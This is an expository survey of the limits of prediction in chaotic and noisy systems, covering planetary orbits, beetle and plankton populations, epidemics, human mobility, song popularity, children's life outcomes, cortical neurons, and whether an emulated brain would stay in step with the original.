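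One per cent of 2,501 simulations is about 25, and the random error in a count of 25 is about 5, so the estimate is accurate to within roughly a fifth, provided the model is right. No single simulation is a credible forecast of Mercury's path, but together they provide the odds, as weather ensembles do for rain. Mogavero and Laskar's simplified model gave matching statistics for how elongated Mercury's orbit becomes over five billion years. The model is so fast that they could also simulate a thousand versions of the solar system for a hundred billion years, far beyond the life of the Sun, to study how the inner planets eventually become unstable.

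These odds depend on small physical effects. General relativity makes Mercury's orbit rotate faster by 0.43 arcseconds a year, which adds up to one degree in about 8,400 years. Mogavero and Laskar call this correction critical, because it moves Mercury away from a resonance with Jupiter that can greatly elongate its orbit. Leaving it out would distort the estimated odds of a collision, and running more simulations would not fix this, because a larger ensemble reduces random error but not an error that every simulation shares.

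An orbit with a short Lyapunov time quickly becomes unpredictable, but it can still wander within a narrow region for a very long time before it leaves. Lecar and colleagues describe simulations of ten copies of the asteroid Helga. In five of them, the Lyapunov time was between 6,000 and 13,000 years, but the asteroid took one to four billion years to have a close encounter with Jupiter. A rule based on other asteroids had predicted about six million years.

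Nobody can check the odds for Mercury by waiting, and there is only one solar system to observe. The asteroid belt provides a better test, because it contains many bodies and chaos has had billions of years to act on them. In 1867 Daniel Kirkwood pointed out that the belt has gaps at certain distances from the Sun. An asteroid in one of these gaps would orbit the Sun three times for each orbit of Jupiter. In the 1980s Jack Wisdom simulated asteroids there and found that an orbit could stay almost circular for more than 100,000 years, then suddenly become elongated enough to cross the orbit of Mars, where a collision or close encounter would eventually remove the asteroid. The chaotic zone he calculated closely matched the width of the observed gap. He had correctly identified a region where almost no asteroids would remain, although his calculation couldn't be used to predict when a particular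 one would leave.

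## Records of ecosystems, epidemics and human societies

Meteorologists and astronomers know their systems' equations, so they can start two simulations from nearly the same state. Nobody has equations of that quality for a lake, an epidemic or a pop chart, and nobody can restart one to see what else might have happened. Researchers usually have to estimate the predictability horizon from a record of a single history, and most of these records are short and inaccurate.

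### Inferring chaos from a record

A record rarely contains the whole state of a system. An ecologist might have yearly counts of one fish species but none of its prey or parasites. Researchers usually use several successive counts to represent the state instead. This can work because the missing variables affect the counts. For example, a year with plenty of prey may lead to more fish the year after. Floris Takens proved in 1981 that enough successive values of one variable are generally enough to represent the state, if the system is deterministic and the measurements are exact.

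Researchers estimate the Lyapunov exponent directly by measuring how quickly similar stretches of the record separate, as Granero Belinchon and colleagues did with wind-tunnel data. Short records contain few pairs of similar stretches. Suppose each count is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, and two stretches of three counts match if their corresponding counts differ by less than a tenth of the range. A record of 30 counts would have two or three matching pairs, while one of 690 counts would have about 1,600. If it takes six counts to represent the state, even the longer record would have only about 11 matching pairs.

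Noise causes another problem, because a hard frost or a counting error can also make two similar stretches of the record diverge. An indirect method avoids this by fitting a model to the record and calculating how fast small differences would grow in the model without noise, but the answer then depends on the model. *Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments* stresses this weakness. It re-analysed Gause's cultures using model-free estimates instead and found signs of chaos in most of them, each of which had only two species.

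Forecasts can also provide evidence of chaos. A good model of a chaotic system predicts it well at first and then gets steadily worse. The same can happen without chaos, when random shocks push a population away from its usual level and it slowly returns. Researchers therefore check whether a nonlinear model forecasts better than the best linear one. Even so, Choi, Chanu and Park (2026) warn in *Learning a quantitative criterion for distinguishing chaos from noise* that noise can produce false signs of chaos if its successive values are correlated. They propose a test based on how well a recurrent neural network predicts the series.

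Better tests may not be enough to confirm nonlinear behaviour in ecology, where researchers regard a series of a few hundred population counts as exceptionally long. In *Ecological systems in a modeling perspective*, Lindström (2026) asks whether such counts can confirm it at all, even when the population's finite size is the only source of noise.

### Flour beetles

One way round the problem is to choose a species with a well-tested model and push it into conditions where the model predicts chaos. R. F. Costantino and colleagues did this in 1997 with the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*, which eats its own young. Their model has three equations, with time in steps of two weeks:

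L(t+1) = bA(t) exp(−c₁L(t) − c₂A(t))
P(t+1) = (1 − m)L(t)
A(t+1) = P(t) exp(−c₃A(t)) + (1 − d)A(t)

L is the number of larvae, P the number of pupae (including the oldest larvae and youngest adults) and A the number of mature adults. Without cannibalism, each adult would produce b larvae per step. The exponential terms are the chances that an egg or a pupa is not eaten, and m and d are the death rates of larvae and adults.

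The researchers kept 24 beetle cultures in milk bottles of flour for 80 weeks and counted the beetles every two weeks. In 21 cultures, they added or removed adults to set adult mortality at 96 per cent per step, compared with less than 1 per cent in the three untouched cultures. They also adjusted the number of young adults to imitate seven values of c₃, from 0 to 1. The model predicted that as c₃ rose, beetle numbers would go from steady to cyclic, then chaotic, and finally settle into a three-step cycle. The counts clustered around the predicted patterns.

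In *Estimating chaos and complex dynamics in an insect population* (2001), Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues, largely the same team, re-examined how certain these labels were. They replaced the earlier description of the noise with one based on chance births and deaths. They then created 2,000 artificial data sets by combining the model with its own prediction errors, and refitted the model to each. At c₃ = 0.35, 83.5 per cent of the refits were chaotic. At c₃ = 0.25, which the 1997 paper had classified as chaotic, nearly all the refits gave a cycle of eight steps.

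The verdict could change because the experiment was short compared with the timescales involved. At c₃ = 0.35, the estimated Lyapunov exponent is 0.096 per step, so the Lyapunov time is about 21 weeks and the whole experiment lasted less than four Lyapunov times. The main alternative to chaos in the refits was a cycle of 19 steps, or 38 weeks, which the beetles could have completed only twice. The model itself is better supported, since its deterministic part accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation in numbers. King, Costantino and colleagues (2003) found in *Anatomy of a chaotic attractor* that chaotic cultures also went through predictable episodes of nearly cyclic behaviour.

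Beetles may not become chaotic without such interference. Brozak, Peralta and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of an LPAA model for Tribolium Growth*, kept a related species, *Tribolium confusum*, for 20 weeks and found no chaos at realistic values of their model's parameters. They suspect that changing the flour and counting the beetles, which destroys eggs, contributed to the fluctuations in the earlier work. Costantino's team changed the flour every two weeks, and Brozak's every eight. The two teams agree about undisturbed beetles, because Costantino's untouched cultures were also stable. The new model, which separates newly emerged adults from mature ones, fitted the data better than the old model in only four of eight groups, so the case for it rests mainly on its more plausible birth rates.

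### Eight years of plankton

In *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008) analysed records of a whole food web. Bacteria, algae, grazers and predators lived in a laboratory tank containing 90 litres of Baltic Sea water. Researchers held light and temperature nearly constant and counted the organisms twice a week. The analysis covered 2,319 days, with 690 data points for each group.

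Numbers rose and fell by several orders of magnitude throughout. A neural network predicted most groups well a few days ahead, explaining 70 to 90 per cent of the variation, but its forecasts were much worse at 15 to 30 days. The network soon outperformed the best linear model. The direct method gave similar Lyapunov exponents for nine of the measured variables, averaging 0.057 per day. The indirect method gave 0.04, with a lower confidence limit of 0.03, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the result.

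Benincà and colleagues compare their horizon of 15 to 30 days with the two-week limit for weather, but the two figures mean different things. An error growing at 0.057 per day increases only about 5.5-fold in 30 days. If forecasts fail by then, the initial error must have been nearly a fifth of the tolerable one. According to the horizon formula, making that initial error ten times smaller would add about 40 days, so the 15 to 30 days look like a practical limit. Random births and deaths would prevent some of this gain, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

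The experiment had only one tank, so nobody knows how a second tank with the same organisms would have behaved. Experiments on single species have given mixed results. In *Intrinsic nonlinear dynamics drive single-species systems*, cultures of single-celled flagellates fluctuated irregularly under constant conditions. Two experiments gave positive Lyapunov exponents, one gave a value near zero, and another gave no reliable estimate.

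### Chaos in the wild

For decades, surveys of wild populations found little chaos, and one classified just one of 634 series as chaotic. Tanya Rogers, Bethany Johnson and Stephan Munch suspected that the methods were at fault. In *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems* (2022), they first tried six tests of chaos on simulated data as short and noisy as real records. Three tests misclassified more than half of either the chaotic or the non-chaotic series. The direct method, for example, classified 66 per cent of the non-chaotic series as chaotic. The most reliable test estimated the Lyapunov exponent from a flexible model fitted to each series. It missed 29 per cent of the chaotic series and wrongly classified 4 per cent of the others as chaotic.

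They applied this test to 172 field records of between 30 and 197 observations, and it classified 34 per cent as chaotic.

| Group | Share of records classified as chaotic (%) |
|---|---|
| Phytoplankton | 81 |
| Zooplankton | 77 |
| Insects | 43 |
| Bony fish | 29 |
| Birds | 18 |
| Mammals | 16 |

Most earlier surveys assumed that a population's next value depends only on its present one, which treats the effects of other species as noise. When Rogers and her colleagues made the same assumption, the share of chaotic records fell from 34 to about 10 per cent. Chaos is also harder to detect in short records. When the team cut the chaotic records to 30 observations, 42 per cent no longer counted as chaotic. If the error rates from the simulations apply to real records, the true share is (0.34 − 0.04)/(0.71 − 0.04), or about 45 per cent.

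The records came from 57 places, and nearly all the plankton records came from one of them. Counting each place once, by its typical record, reduces the chaotic share from 34 to 21 per cent. Errors grew faster for smaller organisms. The exponent was roughly inversely proportional to the sixth root of body mass, so an animal a million times heavier would have a forecast horizon about ten times as long. Rogers reports in *Intermittent instability is widespread in plankton communities* that populations classed as stable over the long run can still have unstable spells, during which forecasts fail sooner.

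Some researchers still think that noise explains the fluctuations of certain communities. *Microbiome association diversity reflects proximity to the edge of instability* (2026) makes this case for microbes. In its model, as in May's, the community becomes unstable when the interactions are too varied. The microbes appear to be stable but close to that threshold, and their fluctuations appear to come from a changing environment. The stable version of the model reproduces certain statistical regularities in species abundance that chaos would generally disrupt. This evidence is indirect, because a different model might produce the same regularities with chaos.

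### Epidemics

In 2019 Samuel Scarpino and Giovanni Petri measured the predictability of infectious diseases with permutation entropy, another of the tests that Rogers and her colleagues found fairly reliable. It uses only the order of successive values. Three weekly case counts, for example, can occur in six orders, ignoring ties. If pᵢ is the share of three-week stretches with order i, then the normalised entropy is

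H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 6

and the predictability is 1 − H. If cases rise every week, only one order occurs, so H is 0 and the predictability is 1. If all six orders are equally common, the predictability is 0.

Scarpino and Petri applied this to historical US records of diseases including measles, influenza and whooping cough. Predictability was high over short periods and fell as the record grew longer. They concluded that forecasting from case counts alone has a limit, but that for many diseases this limit lies beyond the length of a single outbreak. Cases usually rise and then fall within an outbreak, but immunity, contacts between people and the disease itself can change over several outbreaks, so a pattern learnt from one may not fit the next.

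The barrier doesn't apply to forecasts that use other information. A model that includes vaccination and school holidays could anticipate a change that earlier case counts don't show. Scarpino and Petri recommended models of how diseases spread over methods that only extrapolate the counts. Very short records can exaggerate predictability, because ten weekly counts contain only eight three-week stretches and may miss some of the possible orders by chance.

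### A ceiling on predicting people's movements

Entropy can also provide a ceiling on accuracy. In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues studied three months of records from 50,000 mobile phone users, whose phones revealed roughly where they were whenever they used them. For each person, the researchers estimated the entropy S, which is the uncertainty in bits about the person's location in the next hour, given the whole sequence of earlier locations. If the person visits N places, the highest possible share of correct predictions, Π, follows from Fano's inequality:

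S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

The typical uncertainty was about 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing between 1.7 equally likely places. For someone who visits 50 places, this limits prediction accuracy to about 93 per cent, close to the figure Song and colleagues reported for the population. The limit was nearly as high for people who travelled long distances.

Much of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. A forecaster can be right for most of the night by predicting that a sleeping person will still be at home in an hour. In 2017, Edin Ikanovic and Anders Mollgaard used GPS records from 604 people to study where a person would go next, instead of where the person would be in the next short interval. The ceiling on predictability fell from above 90 per cent to 71 per cent.

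The ceiling also depends on which information the forecaster has. Xu and colleagues relate such ceilings to the Bayes error rate, the lowest error any method can achieve with given inputs. A ceiling calculated from the entropy of past locations doesn't apply to a forecaster who can read the person's calendar. The calculation also assumes that routines stay the same, but Xu and colleagues cite evidence that natural disasters change how predictable people's movements are.

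### The same songs in eight worlds

Researchers can rarely rerun a society's history. In the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did something like this on a small scale. About 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with no downloads.

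Different songs became popular in different worlds. The song "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among visitors who saw no download counts, but first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. When the website listed songs in order of popularity, the gap between hits and failures grew and success became even harder to predict.

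This is much stronger evidence than a failed forecast in a single history. The songs were identical in every world, so even a forecaster who knew everything about them could not have predicted from that alone which world would favour "Lockdown". The visitors and their order of arrival differed between worlds, so a forecaster who knew every visitor's tastes might have done better. Early download counts would also have helped. The experiment therefore shows a limit on predicting hits before release, but not that the outcome remained uncertain until the end.

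### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Salganik also helped organise the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020. It used a long-running study of 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables recorded between a child's birth and age nine. The organisers gave researchers the data and some of the outcomes at age 15, and asked them to predict the rest. The six outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

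The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect prediction. The best predictions from the 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than when guessing the average. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables, three of them about the mother when the child was born.

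Many teams using different methods failed in similar ways, so better algorithms alone seem unlikely to solve the problem with these data. These failures don't show that the limit is intrinsic, however. The data had about three times as many variables as families, so even a good method could mistake coincidences for patterns. A study of more families would reduce this error. The data could also have left out something important. In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that both problems contributed to the errors. Some of what shaped a child's life was missing from the data, and some happened after age nine, when the data ended.

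More data would give a fuller picture of families' circumstances when the children were nine, but a survey at that age can't record an accident four years later. A forecaster might predict some such events with data on employers, neighbours and schools, though each would bring its own uncertainty. The Challenge establishes a practical limit on accuracy for one data set, but nobody has reliably estimated the intrinsic limit for life outcomes. Such an estimate requires many people with nearly the same history, and with thousands of variables no two families are nearly the same.

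### Forecasts that change the outcome

Models of living systems can go out of date as the parts adapt. Costantino and his colleagues regularly replaced the adult beetles in their experiment with others from separate stocks, in case the beetles evolved. Drivers adapt within days, and when they change routes to use a new road, traffic can slow across the whole network, an effect known as Braess's paradox, which Xu and colleagues describe. A planner who assumes that drivers will keep to their old routes would predict faster traffic.

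People can also respond to the forecast itself, which weather can't do. Suppose an epidemic would cause 100,000 cases if nobody published a forecast, and that every 10 cases in a published forecast frighten people enough to prevent 6. If the forecast is f, the number of cases is

g(f) = 100,000 − 0.6f

A forecast of 100,000 cases would lead to 40,000 and look badly wrong, even though 100,000 would have occurred without it. An accurate public forecast has to equal the number of cases that follow its publication, so f = g(f), which here gives 62,500. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a forecast exists whenever the outcome lies within fixed bounds and depends continuously on the forecast.

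Even when an accurate forecast exists, it can be hard to find. Suppose an epidemic would cause 100,000 cases if nobody responded to the forecast, and every 10 forecast cases prevent 6. A forecaster who starts at 100,000 and always publishes the last result as the next forecast would announce 40,000, then 76,000, and would gradually approach the accurate forecast of 62,500. If every 10 forecast cases prevented 15, the accurate forecast would be 40,000, but the same procedure would move away from it even if it started nearby. If people respond abruptly, there may be no accurate forecast. For example, if everyone avoids a beach when crowds are forecast and everyone goes when they aren't, any public forecast will be wrong.

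Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. In a follow-up to the Music Lab, published in 2008, Salganik and Watts showed visitors false download counts that reversed the songs' real ranking. Most songs that appeared popular then became more popular, and most that appeared unpopular became less so. The very best songs still recovered in the long run. Visitors downloaded fewer songs overall.

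## Recordings and simulations of nervous systems

A brain, like a society, cannot be restarted from an earlier state, but neuroscientists can make the same tiny change in a living brain thousands of times and average the results to see whether the change grows. A natural change to try is adding a single spike, the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends to other neurons when its voltage passes a threshold. The disturbance spreads through the network if one extra spike causes more than one further spike on average, and dies out if it causes less than one.

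### One extra spike in a rat's cortex

*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) estimated this number for anaesthetised rats, in the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. A neuron there connects to between 1,000 and 2,000 others, too many to record at once, so the researchers multiplied the number of connections by the chance that an input through one connection triggers an extra spike.

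To find that chance, they inserted an electrode into each of 40 neurons and injected small pulses of current shaped like natural inputs. In one neuron, a typical small pulse raised the probability of a spike in the next 5 milliseconds by 0.004, an effect that shows up only in the average of many trials. After scaling the results to the size of a natural input, they put the average chance at 0.019, which gives

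1,500 × 0.019 ≈ 28 extra spikes

The margin of error is 13 either way. The disturbance levels off because some of the extra spikes come from inhibitory neurons, which stop other neurons from firing, so extra and missing spikes increasingly cancel out. If each of the 28 instead caused 28 more, and so on, there would be about 17 million extra spikes after five rounds.

In a second experiment, the researchers did add single spikes, by giving 13,000 brief pulses to ten neurons. Each pulse was strong enough to trigger a spike, and the researchers recorded nearby neurons with a 16-channel probe. From the first experiment, they expected the neighbours' firing rate to rise by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second. It rose by 0.03 to 0.065 in the first 10 to 20 milliseconds. This supports the estimate of 28, although that figure is still calculated rather than counted directly.

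Although every spike disturbs the network strongly, London and colleagues think that the cortex relies mainly on a rate code, in which the average firing rate of many neurons carries the information and the exact timing of spikes carries little. Activity in the cortex stays within bounds, so if differences grow in some directions, they must shrink in others, and information about which spike started a disturbance is soon lost. The disturbances also make each neuron's voltage fluctuate by an estimated 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts. To fire at a precise moment despite this noise, a neuron needs a large, sudden jump in voltage. In the team's recordings, jumps fast enough for a precision of one millisecond happened about once every three hours per neuron.

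They limited this conclusion to slowly changing stimuli and more complex processing, because other researchers had found millisecond timing in the first response to a sudden stimulus. The exam for the University of Cambridge's *Control & Computation in Living Systems* (2025) reprints the paper and offers an optional question on whether the argument about coding is sound. The argument is weakest where it relies on large jumps in voltage being rare, since anaesthesia may suppress them. According to the review *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, recordings from living animals show quiet periods interrupted by large, brief jumps, as if many inputs had arrived together.

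Awake animals also seem to keep track of a disturbance for a short time. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, used light to make single neurons fire in the visual cortex of six awake mice, usually adding one to seven spikes. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 per cent of the other recorded neurons fired more, and fewer than 1 per cent fired less. An algorithm could use the activity of these other neurons to identify which of up to ten neurons the researchers had stimulated, with about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among ten.

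This conflicts with the claim that activity can't reveal which neuron caused a disturbance. But several spikes are easier to trace than one, and the information disappeared soon after the stimulation ended, so both studies suggest that the cortex loses such information quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues explain their results with a simulated network in which each spike leads to about one more on average, far fewer than 28. The two numbers measure different things, because 28 is the number of extra spikes in the first round only, before inhibition cancels any.

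### Why balanced networks are so sensitive

Cortical neurons fire so irregularly that their spikes look random. In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into neurons in slices of rat cortex, and each neuron spiked at nearly the same times in every trial, often to within a millisecond. With a constant current, the timing drifted from one trial to the next. This suggests that the irregularity in a living brain comes mostly from neurons' inputs rather than from the way they produce spikes.

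*Chaos in neuronal networks with balanced excitatory and inhibitory activity* (van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky, 1996) explained the irregular inputs as what remains after excitation and inhibition nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron receives about 10,000 excitatory inputs in a short period, each supplying a hundredth of the voltage it needs to fire. Together they supply about 100 times that voltage, so the neuron would fire constantly if inhibition didn't cancel nearly all of it. If the inputs arrive independently, their number varies by about 100, the square root of 10,000. A hundred inputs supply the voltage needed to fire, so the neuron fires whenever this random variation happens to be large enough.

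The network creates the variation itself and needs no outside randomness. The balance arises without fine tuning in large networks with sparse and fairly strong connections, and these networks are strongly chaotic even when the outside input is constant. *Chaotic Balanced State in a Model of Cortical Circuits*, their longer paper of 1998, showed the chaos by following how small differences between starting states grow.

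How chaotic such a network is depends on how the model represents a neuron. Monteforte and Wolf (2010), in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, compared their own results with those of earlier models:

| Model of a neuron | Largest Lyapunov exponent in a balanced network |
|---|---|
| On/off unit | Infinite |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire neuron (inhibitory networks) | Negative |
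| Theta neuron | Positive and finite |

In the first model, a unit is either on or off, so an arbitrarily small difference in input can flip it and immediately become a full-sized difference. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires as soon as it reaches the threshold. Networks of these neurons can fire as irregularly as those in the first model while small differences between two runs die out. A theta neuron also includes the build-up to a spike, when the voltage accelerates away from the threshold and small differences grow.

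Monteforte and Wolf calculated all the Lyapunov exponents of their networks and added up the positive ones to get the entropy rate, which was roughly one bit per spike per neuron. Researchers think a spike in the sensory cortex carries about that much information about a stimulus. The network would therefore erase stimulus information about as fast as it received it, and little would remain after the immediate response. In recordings that Monteforte and Wolf cite, the first spike after a whisker moved carried 83 per cent of the information about the movement.

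Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) later found, in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, that a more realistic spike makes the chaos much weaker. They modified the theta neuron so that they could vary how sharply a spike begins. A sharper start makes the neuron more unstable at the threshold, so the largest Lyapunov exponent, a measure of chaos, rises at first. But the neuron also passes through the unstable stage faster, so fewer inputs arrive in time to alter the spike. Beyond a certain sharpness, this second effect outweighs the first and the exponent falls. Long periods of nearly stable activity then alternate with short bursts of strong chaos. If spikes start sharply enough, the chaos disappears, except in networks with strong excitation.

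The same trend appeared in a model of a full column of cortex with 77,169 neurons and about 285 million connections. Engelken and colleagues argue that real cortical neurons are sharp enough to be in the range with only occasional bursts, and suspect that this makes the cortex easier for its inputs to control.

They also found that the firing rates and irregularity of the spikes hardly changed as the network went from chaotic to stable. Irregular firing is therefore not evidence that a brain is chaotic, even though the balanced model was originally meant to explain such firing. Experiments that disturb a brain and measure the response provide better evidence.

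### How input makes responses repeatable

A brain constantly receives signals from the senses, and these can suppress chaos. In 2010 Kanaka Rajan, Larry Abbott and Haim Sompolinsky added oscillating inputs to the random neural network that Sompolinsky had helped introduce in 1988. Strong enough inputs stopped the chaos, and the strength needed depended on their frequency.

The shape of the response function φ suggests why. Near zero activity, its slope is 1, so with a coupling strength g of 1.5, the product of slope and coupling is 1.5 and small differences grow. Strong input pushes the units to where φ levels off. If the typical slope there is 0.6, the product is 0.9 and small differences shrink. This calculation is rough because the slope varies between units and over time.

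In 2010 Mark Churchland and colleagues reported that the activity of neurons in several cortical areas of monkeys and cats varied less from trial to trial when a stimulus appeared, whether the animals were awake or anaesthetised. We would expect this if the stimulus suppressed chaos, but it could also happen if the stimulus reduced slow changes in alertness that affect many neurons together.

In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) reduced this ambiguity by tracking the whiskers of mice as they touched objects. In the layer they studied, more than 70 per cent of spikes came within milliseconds of a touch. The number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is mathematically possible. A neuron can't fire half a spike, so one that averages 0.5 spikes per touch must fire on some touches and stay silent on others,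 which gives a variance of at least 0.25. A random process with the same average, in which each spike is independent of the others, would have a variance of 0.5.

This was the same region of the cortex in which London and colleagues found such high sensitivity, though in a different layer and species. The results are compatible if the network's response to a touch is reliable at first and then becomes unreliable. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in a detailed simulation of rat cortex. Without outside input, the simulated network was chaotic, but even weak input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, briefly overcame the chaos and produced reliable spike times.

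Not every input has this effect. London and colleagues stimulated the whiskers continuously in some of their experiments, and this did not measurably change how strongly neurons responded to a small pulse. Their animals were anaesthetised, which may have weakened the effect of touch on the network.

### Noise and chaos in whole-brain recordings

When a spike arrives at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the synapse may or may not release its chemical signal. In the simulation by Nolte and colleagues, this random release was a critical part of the variability, and the chaotic network amplified it. Noise and chaos can therefore jointly explain variability in a brain, and removing either could make activity much more repeatable.

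AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure voltages on the scalp, as unpredictable but hard to classify as chaotic or noisy, except in unusual states such as an epileptic seizure. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of a huge number of neurons, so the recording can look identical at two moments when the neurons are doing different things. If the recording then develops differently after each moment, the cause could be chaos, random release of neurotransmitter at synapses, or an initial difference that the electrodes missed.

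Longer recordings are of limited help because the direct test for chaos needs pairs of similar stretches, as it does for population records, and such pairs become extremely rare when many readings are needed to represent the state. If each state consists of 20 independent, evenly spread readings, and two states match only when every reading agrees to within a tenth of its range, an EEG that takes 250 readings a second would need to run for about 26 hours to contain one matching pair. With 30 readings per state, it would need to run for about 12 years. In the balanced networks of Monteforte and Wolf, the number of variables needed to describe the chaos grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so a brain could easily require far more than 30.

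Seizures are easier to study because many neurons fire together during them, so far fewer variables may be enough to describe them. Finding chaos in a seizure would therefore be weak evidence about whether ordinary thought is chaotic.

### How well models forecast neural activity

ZAPBench, a benchmark that Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues released in 2025, tests how well models predict activity across nearly a whole brain. It contains about two hours of recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, with roughly one image per second. Models receive a stretch of past activity and forecast the activity in the next 32 images, or about 30 seconds. The benchmark scores the forecasts by their average absolute error, which doesn't translate into a share of variance explained.

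Thirty seconds is much longer than the fraction of a second in which an extra spike seems to disrupt a local network. But the images show a slow chemical signal that follows a neuron's recent activity, so a model can forecast them well without predicting any individual spike. Like the weather models that leave out individual storms, it forecasts a coarse-grained system.

In 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues published a model of the mouse visual cortex. They trained it on recordings from mice watching films, and it could predict how neurons would respond to new films and to kinds of images not in the training data. At each moment, the model receives the film up to that moment, so unlike a weather model, it doesn't have to project the brain's activity into the future by itself.

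The scores for such models also need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues used a normalised correlation, which compares predictions with the part of the response that repeats when the mouse sees the same film again. Suppose 40 per cent of the variance in a neuron's activity is repeatable. A model that predicted the repeatable part perfectly would get the top score of 1, but would explain only 40 per cent of the variance during any single viewing. The other 60 per cent could be noise, chaos, or the result of something the mouse was doing or thinking. A high score therefore shows that a model can predict the film's repeatable effect on the cortex, but not how predictable the rest of the activity is.

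### Would a copied brain stay in step?

AI Impacts claims that a copy of a brain, made as accurately as physics permits, would not "accurately model the behavior of that brain for more than a second". Its argument is that chaos in neurons typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second. But a prediction can stay useful for many Lyapunov times. By the horizon formula, a copy accurate to one part in 10¹⁰ would stay useful for 23 of them, which is about 12 seconds if the Lyapunov time is half a second and about half a second if it is 20 milliseconds. The claim therefore holds only if the Lyapunov time is very short or there is another source of error.

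Random release of neurotransmitter at synapses is such a source. Even if the copy were perfect at the start, its synapses would soon release when the original's didn't. London and colleagues' estimate suggests that the extra spikes this causes would spread very fast. If each round of spikes takes 10 to 20 milliseconds, five rounds take no more than a tenth of a second. The copy may therefore match the original's exact pattern of spikes for less than one second, if awake human brains are as sensitive as the cortex of an anaesthetised rat.

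The copy could match the original for longer if someone kept correcting it with new measurements, as in feedback control. If each of the roughly 100 billion neurons in a human brain fired once a second, with an entropy rate of one bit per spike as in Monteforte and Wolf's networks, these corrections would require at least 100 billion bits of data per second. No existing device can record every neuron in a human brain.

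The claim seems too strong when applied to behaviour. If the brain relies on average firing rates, as London and colleagues believe, two brains can have different spikes and still behave the same way. For example, the original and the copy would still give the same name when asked, long after their spikes had stopped matching. AI Impacts accepts that some behaviour is predictable, because the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic or because the chaos may have stable statistics. Similarly, the fastest error growth in turbulence is a poor guide to how long the largest eddies remain predictable.

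Some differences between spikes would still affect behaviour. *The Effect of Single Pyramidal Neuron Firing Within Layer 2/3* summarises conflicting experiments. In some, activity in one neuron moved a whisker or switched the wider cortex between active and quiet states, but in another, several dozen neurons had to fire together before a mouse would respond in a task. Close decisions are probably the most sensitive. Suppose a person makes one small choice every second, and noise decides one choice in a thousand. The copy and the original would then first act differently after about 17 minutes on average. These numbers are invented, but they show that the first difference could take much longer than a second to appear and still far less than a day. After that, the two would have different experiences and memories, and their behaviour would continue to diverge.

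### One person's future and typical behaviour

Whole-brain emulation means simulating a brain in enough detail to reproduce what it does. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos makes this far harder, and perhaps impossible on an ordinary computer. An emulation has to leave out everything below some level of detail. If a neuron is chaotic, they argue, a simple model of it won't be enough, and the emulation must include its proteins. If the proteins amplify still smaller disturbances, the emulation must include the atoms.

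The computing power an emulation needs rises steeply with its level of detail. AI Impacts cites estimates of 10¹² to 10¹⁷ calculations per second for an emulation at the level of neurons and their connections, about 10²¹ at the level of proteins, and 10⁴³ if the emulation has to follow the random motion of molecules.

This argument is convincing if the aim is to reproduce one person's exact future. But more detail wouldn't achieve that either, because even if an emulation included every molecule, its builders would still have to guess how each one will be jostled. If the aim is to reproduce how the person typically behaves, the emulation doesn't need to follow the small-scale chaos. Random noise with the same statistics can replace the missing detail, and the emulation's own chaos will amplify that noise. Simulations of turbulence show that the range of possible outcomes can be predictable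 even when the particular outcome isn't.

AI Impacts suggests that chaos is probably useful to brains, since evolution would otherwise have removed more of it. This is uncertain because balanced networks become chaotic without any tuning, so the chaos could be a side effect of strong, sparse connections. Even if brains need chaos, an emulation could use its own chaos, which wouldn't have to match the original brain's.

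Running an emulation of this kind many times could also predict more than running it once. AI Impacts compares a detailed brain model to a weather simulation, which does worse than historical averages beyond its prediction horizon. But someone could run an emulation a thousand times with different noise, as weather services do with their models, and count how often the emulated person accepts a job offer. This would give a probability for that particular person, which an average over other people can't provide.

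This works only if the person's statistics are predictable. Heninger and Johnson note that chaotic systems can have several long-run patterns of behaviour, or patterns that change unpredictably. A chance meeting could lead someone into a new career, and after ten years their habits might differ from those of a copy that missed the meeting. Many runs could reveal both outcomes, but only if the emulation also included the people and events around the person.

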